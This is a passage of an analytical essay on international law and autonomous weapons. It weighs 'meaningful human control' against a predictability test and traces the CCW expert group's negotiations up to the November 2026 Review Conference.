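The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller gives the fullest reply in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023). He argues that critics who complain that machines decide whom to kill are themselves treating machines as human. His examples include Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini, who in 2017 called such killing illegitimate because a machine carries out the decision without human judgment. Heller answers, much as Schuller did, that weapons only execute targeting rules and that the people who set those rules have made the decision. He also accuses critics of a romantic view of war in which most killing happens face to face.

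This argument is effective against the claim that machines decide, but less so against Human Rights Watch's point that the people who wrote the targeting rules were not thinking about this person at this moment. Yet gunners who shell a map reference are not thinking about a particular person either, so Human Rights Watch has to explain why killing by target profile is worse, or accept that its objection also applies to much of ordinary warfare. In a chapter of *The Cambridge Handbook of Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, the political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus similarly concluded that some of the arguments from responsibility, dignity and human agency fail to distinguish autonomous weapons from established ones, but that autonomous weapons are currently problematic because they are unpredictable.

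Another objection is that an overall error rate is not a judgment about a particular attack. An average can also hide large differences between groups of people. Human Rights Watch cites a study of three commercial systems that classified faces by gender. Their error rates were at most 0.8% for light-skinned men, but for darker-skinned women they were more than 20% in one system and more than 34% in the other two. In another test, a model predicted that a person travelling backwards in a wheelchair would move forwards, and more data only increased its confidence in that prediction. Developers can measure errors separately for each group and setting, which would make Schuller's test stricter, but a commander would still have to decide whether a given rate is acceptable for a given attack.

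Wood gives the example of a commander attacking an enemy command centre in a city. The building usually has five to ten civilians inside, and there are offices next door. A bomb would kill everyone in the building. A small armed drone would kill the soldiers but also three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Wood argues that the drone does not violate the principle of distinction, since the commander directs it at the command centre. Wood also argues that if twenty civilian deaths would be proportionate, the law requires the commander to choose the drone over the bomb.

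The argument is strong if the choice is between those two weapons. But its strength comes from the commander's detailed knowledge of one building, so it illustrates human judgment about a particular attack as well as prediction. It gives little support to a weapon that roams a region looking for command centres. The same drone with a person checking each target might also be better than either weapon. If that were feasible and saved the person with the mop, Wood's own reasoning would require it.

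The remaining objection is about responsibility. A commander is criminally responsible for subordinates' crimes if the commander knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. Human Rights Watch argues that operators often cannot foresee what an autonomous weapon will do and certainly cannot punish it. Victims would also rarely win a lawsuit against the manufacturer, at least in the United States, where the law usually shields defence contractors.

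Schuller's test removes part of this problem by excluding weapons whose compliance nobody can predict. But if an approved weapon hits the wrong target in one of every 200 attacks on average, there is about a 63% chance of at least one such mistake over 200 attacks. Its users can foresee that a mistake will probably happen, but not in which attack. A better record also makes the decision to use the weapon more reasonable, so it is harder to blame anyone for its remaining mistakes.

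Heller thinks critics greatly overstate these gaps and sees no significant difference between soldiers and autonomous weapons in criminal responsibility. Ordinary guided missiles also go astray without anyone having committed a crime. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, go further and argue that responsibility is secondary and the crucial moral question is whether the weapons redistribute risk fairly. *Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes a more practical remedy, in which commanders give advance directives that connect them morally and legally to a weapon operating far away and much later. This would help show who authorised what, but it would not make anyone guilty of a mistake that no reasonable person would have prevented.

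### The case against meaningful human control

Critics most often complain that "meaningful human control" is vague. Heller, who would replace it with "meaningful human certification", notes that states disagree about what it requires. Roff made a similar complaint about her own concept in *Magnifying human confusion* (2024), an essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law. She wrote that Moyes had privately called it a "political concept", meant to get states to negotiate, and that ten years of debate had turned its requirements into "sliding goal posts".

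Reasonable predictability has a milder form of the same problem. Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describe predictability as a spectrum. Armies are unlikely to use weapons at either extreme, so a ban on "unpredictable" weapons would have to draw a line in between. Blanchard and colleagues would also consider how much harm a weapon could do, and might accept a very unpredictable one if its effects were negligible.

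Others would set the required level of predictability separately for each use. Wood cites *Predictability, Distinction & Due Care* (2022), by Alexander Blanchard and Mariarosaria Taddeo, for the concern that unpredictability makes a weapon's use inherently indiscriminate. He replies that a weapon need only be "predictable enough for a particular mission", so less predictable weapons have fewer lawful uses. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* (2024) likewise treats reliability as a guide to particular uses and a poor basis for blanket conclusions. This use-by-use approach fits the stricter, Versoix version of Schuller's test, and it means that a weapons review before deployment is not enough on its own.

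A second complaint is that human approval can be nominal, partly because of automation bias and speed. Hua adds that a supervisor cannot usefully intervene when the machine has much better information. Some of the best evidence for this complaint comes from Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for meaningful human control. Armies already use software that suggests targets and leaves the decision to attack to a person. Human Rights Watch reports that some of these tools rely on imprecise mobile phone locations and cannot confirm who is carrying the phone, and that their use has in some cases risked violating the law. It concludes that weapons without meaningful human control would be more dangerous still. That may be right, but the evidence also shows that a human decision gives little protection when the person cannot check the software's suggestion.

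Critics also object that existing law does not require meaningful human control. Hua calls it an academic concept outside existing IHL and accepts it only as a guide to designing and using weapons lawfully. Campaigners can largely concede this, since they want a treaty to create the rule. But the objection counts against the claim that a weapon already breaks the law merely because no human approves each strike.

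The defenders' best answer to most of these complaints is that control was never meant to require a person at the trigger. Roff describes it as a set of processes and rules by which people manage the use of force. Like Horowitz and Scharre, she points out that people lose physical control of any weapon once they release it. Human Rights Watch's list is similarly broad and includes operators who understand the system, predictable and reliable technology, the ability to intervene, and limits on the area, duration and types of target. An essay published by the Hoover Institution applies control to the weapon's whole life. People have least control when they use an autonomous weapon and most when they decide whether to build it, so the essay recommends also looking for responsibility in design, testing and training, as investigators do after an aircraft crash.

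This answer makes nominal approval less of a problem, because nobody has to rely on one hurried person at a screen. It also brings meaningful human control much closer to Schuller's position. Roff now thinks the phrase means essentially the same as the American "appropriate human judgment", and she leaves open whether people must act close in time to the use of force. She writes that if a weapon can be used lawfully, it does not necessarily matter whether lawyers assess it attack by attack, although she and Moyes had made such assessment their most demanding requirement in 2016.

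Her example is an aircraft that flies to given coordinates, assesses threats with its own computers, picks a missile, fires and flies home. She thinks it could be entirely permissible under meaningful human control. Schuller could agree if people could predict its compliance. Human Rights Watch would still ask whether an operator could intervene, and would ban the aircraft if it targeted people.

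## 2017 to November 2026: What states in Geneva did with the two ideas

The GGE first met in November 2017, the year Schuller published his main article. It decides by consensus, so it could adopt only wording that both the supporters of a ban and the main military powers would accept. The first such wording was a list of eleven guiding principles, which the CCW's members endorsed in 2019.

The principles mention neither "meaningful human control" nor predictability. They state that IHL applies fully to autonomous weapons and that "human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons systems must be retained", because accountability cannot be transferred to a machine. Instead of control, they refer to "human-machine interaction", which may take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life and should ensure that the weapon's use complies with the law. States that wanted a person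 to judge each attack could accept this wording, and so could Israel, which thought earlier judgment was enough. The wording also fits Schuller's view that programming alone can be enough, because it makes compliance the purpose of the interaction and does not specify when the interaction must happen.

In May 2021 the ICRC went further and recommended banning autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, as well as those that apply force against people. It said all others should attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, and only where there are no civilians. It also said users should limit the area, duration and scale of the attack, supervise the weapon and be able to switch it off in time.

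The first ban resembles Schuller's test but is stricter, since people may be able to predict what an opaque weapon will do without being able to explain it. The second would prohibit even a gun that reliably recognises enemy uniforms. Schuller's submarine hunter could meet most of the other limits, but nobody can supervise it or switch it off while it is out of contact. Schuller had spoken at the ICRC's Versoix meeting, but predictability also came first in Roff and Moyes's list, so the first ban's resemblance to his test does not show that the ICRC borrowed from him. In August 2026 the ICRC (2026) was still asking for a ban on systems that target people directly.

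### The compromise phrase

Pakistan's delegate later recalled that at the end of the GGE's 2023 session, at one or two in the morning, the group "ended up deleting almost everything from the report". The remark is in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript of a later session. In November 2023, the CCW's members gave the GGE a new mandate, running until the Review Conference in 2026, to agree on "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". So delegates could draft the contents of a possible treaty without deciding whether there would be one. The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, collected their proposals in a "rolling text", which he revised after each round of talks.

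Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* summarises the version of 8 November 2024, which included a ban on using weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement". The phrase combined the campaigners' word, "control", with "judgment", which the United States and Israel preferred. It also replaced "meaningful", which implies a minimum, with "context-appropriate", which lets the required amount vary. For the submarine hunter, a navy could argue that setting the cutoff and the patrol area beforehand was enough control for the deep sea. Roff and Moyes's 2016 standard would have ruled out that argument because it required a separate human judgment about each attack.

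The phrase therefore did not settle the dispute. The chair circulated a background paper on it in 2025, but delegations were still debating its meaning that September, according to *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) by Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. France wanted people to exercise control and judgment during development and programming and when they set the limits of a system's operation. It thought the degree and timing of both should depend on the system, the mission and the context, according to the Lieber Institute's *Unity in Principle, Variation in Practice*.

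*CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) includes the phrase as a requirement, after the prohibitions. (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapons systems, the CCW's name for these weapons.) The placement matters because a state can more easily claim that it meets a flexible requirement than that its weapon falls outside a ban. At an informal consultation in January 2026, one delegation insisted that states should prohibit unpredictable systems and systems that do not allow for either meaningful or context-appropriate human control.

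### How the language on predictability came back

Reaching Critical Will reported that participants in the January consultation also asked for the return of language on predictability, traceability and reliability, which they had agreed earlier but which was missing from the new text. At the formal session in March, Belgium argued that armies needed such language too, because commanders would be held accountable if something went wrong and so "demand systems that provide predictable and controllable effects".

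The language returned in a draft of the final report, which the chair circulated on 7 July. In August the ICRC (2026) described paragraph 39(c) of the draft as requiring "predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability" in how the weapons function. Predictability and reliability help people forecast how an attack will go, while traceability and explainability are at least as useful afterwards, for finding out what went wrong and who was responsible.

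The ICRC thought that this paragraph and a prohibition on using autonomous weapons if "their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited as required by IHL" together put the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks into practice. Schuller had also linked unpredictable weapons to indiscriminate ones. Like his test, the prohibition requires people to foresee only what bears on IHL. The December version referred to effects "in the circumstances of their use", so a general finding that a weapon can be used lawfully somewhere would not be enough. This is close to the stricter version of the test that Schuller gave at Versoix. But the prohibition also requires users to be able to limit the effects.

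Supporters of meaningful human control saw predictability as compatible with it. Stop Killer Robots, as the Campaign is now called, described an adequate understanding of a system's effects as "a key component of meaningful human control" and said that this understanding depends partly on predictability and reliability. According to United Nations transcripts, one delegation at the GGE welcomed the new terms because they provided the foundations for meaningful human control.

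Other delegations objected that the terms were not agreed in IHL and had no shared interpretation. On 3 September, with a day and a half left, the chair kept the paragraph but added explanations of what the terms meant in this context. He also weakened the text slightly, as the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) transcript for that day shows. He said an understanding of the weapon was difficult to ensure, so the draft would ensure only that the weapon "can be understood". On its face, the new wording requires the necessary knowledge to be available but does not require the person who uses the weapon to have it.

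The chair dropped another paragraph altogether. The December version had required states to refrain from making, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with IHL. Some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and the chair feared that "should" would weaken existing obligations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. It left a gap under both standards, because each depends on decisions that people make long before an attack.

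### What the GGE adopted

The human role was the hardest issue at the last session, and the chair moved the paragraphs on it into informal evening talks. The resulting phrase was "control and human judgment". Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged the group to attach "human" to both nouns. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the earlier wording, "human judgment and control", but accepted the change because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. The new order keeps "human judgment" as a unit, as in the American directive.

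On 4 September, shortly before the adoption, the chair stated for the record how the group understood its description of an autonomous weapon. The chair distinguished between attacks in which the people responsible have themselves picked out a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation, and attacks in which they give the weapon a class of targets and let it determine which objects to attack. A weapon used in the second way falls within the description. Schuller had argued at Versoix that a human who describes a target narrowly has selected it, even if a machine finds it. Under the chair's distinction, the weapon in his submarine example falls within the description, because "enemy submarines in this area" is a class and the machine picks the individual boats. The GGE's elements therefore apply to the weapon, but this does not make it unlawful.

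Turkey then said it would join the consensus on the understanding that the references to control and human judgment "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL" and do not require constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. It added, according to the United Nations transcript, that autonomous functions could run within mission limits that a person had authorised beforehand. Turkey spoke only for itself, but the report needed its consent, and other states can now cite its reading.

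The GGE adopted the report by consensus that evening. The chair summarised it the following week for the committee preparing the CCW's Review Conference, as recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said that the report requires control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict and specifies how people exercise them. Italy added that people may do so "directly or indirectly", which leaves room for control through programming. On predictability, the chair described risk-reduction measures based on a requirement that the weapons' use and anticipated effects in different circumstances "can be understood". His summary does not use the words predictability, reliability or traceability, but this requirement shows that at least the central idea behind them survived, in the weaker form of 3 September.

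Supporters of a treaty were disappointed. Austria told the committee that a few delegations had made last-minute, "partly fundamental" changes and that important paragraphs were gone. Panama regretted the loss of measures explaining how to apply human judgment and control in practice. According to a commentary on the Lieber Institute's website, the report "does little more than reiterate" existing IHL. That is a fair criticism of a text meant to fill gaps in the law, but a much weaker one for anyone who, like Schuller, thought the law already contained the answer. Human Rights Watch still considered the report a sufficient basis for negotiations (*UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, 2026).

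### Where the states stood

By August 2026, more than 70 states, 66 of them members of the CCW, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's elements, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). A year earlier, 42 states had said so in a joint statement read by Brazil (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). Stop Killer Robots wanted a binding treaty and kept using its own phrase, telling the GGE in March 2026 that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control (Stop Killer Robots, 2026).

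The UN General Assembly, which had passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, supported the same course. In resolution 80/57, it called on the CCW's members to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". According to Stop Killer Robots (2025), 156 states backed the draft. But the Assembly can only recommend, and a single objection can block a decision in the CCW.

The United States praised the adopted paragraphs on "control and human judgment" as a critical advance. It wanted experts to spend several more years studying how existing IHL applies and when states should review modified weapons, and it wanted voluntary exchanges about national practice. The Department of Defense had kept the main requirements of its own directive when it reissued it in January 2023. The new version replaced the chairman of the Joint Chiefs with the vice chairman as one of the approving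 officials, required AI-enabled weapons to follow the department's ethical principles for AI, and created a working group to advise on approvals.

Russia also called human control an important element in ensuring compliance with IHL, but held that each state should choose the forms and methods of that control. It saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and thought that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. Russia thus used the campaigners' term but left no common standard by which others could judge whether a state had met it.

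China welcomed the report and said it supported the continuous development of rules within the CCW. Its earlier proposals were narrow. In a 2018 working paper, it listed five features of the weapons it meant, including that humans could not intervene or stop them once started and that they could learn in ways "exceeding human expectations". Such learning is a kind of unpredictability, but if a weapon must have all five features, one with an off switch would fall outside the definition. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* describes China's commitment to human control as rhetorical, with ample room for interpretation.

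India called the agreed elements "a strong and carefully balanced foundation" and wanted the group to keep deliberating, including on how states were applying them. It opposed any rule that would stigmatise the technology or hold back legitimate research.

### The Review Conference

Before the Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules. On the last day, Russia repeatedly raised objections and proposed minor amendments, and the talks ran past their deadline, according to The Straits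 Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026).

The conference agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, ABC News reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The GGE will keep drafting and will also recommend whether the result should have legal force, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). Because the GGE decides by consensus, opponents of a treaty can block that recommendation too. By the end of November 2026, neither "meaningful human control" nor a test of predictability had become a new treaty rule.

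Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", though she acknowledged that others might view it less favourably. The Campaign called it a "watered-down mandate". The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. On 24 November its president, Spoljaric, argued at the UN Security Council that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities "beyond the limits of human control" (Spoljaric 2026, *ICRC president*).

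Some campaigners now want to move negotiations outside the CCW so that no single state has a veto. South Africa, which favours a treaty, warned in September that this would deepen divisions, and Russia called it counterproductive. States that want a treaty could write one without Russia or the United States and include "meaningful human control" in it, but it would bind only the states that joined.
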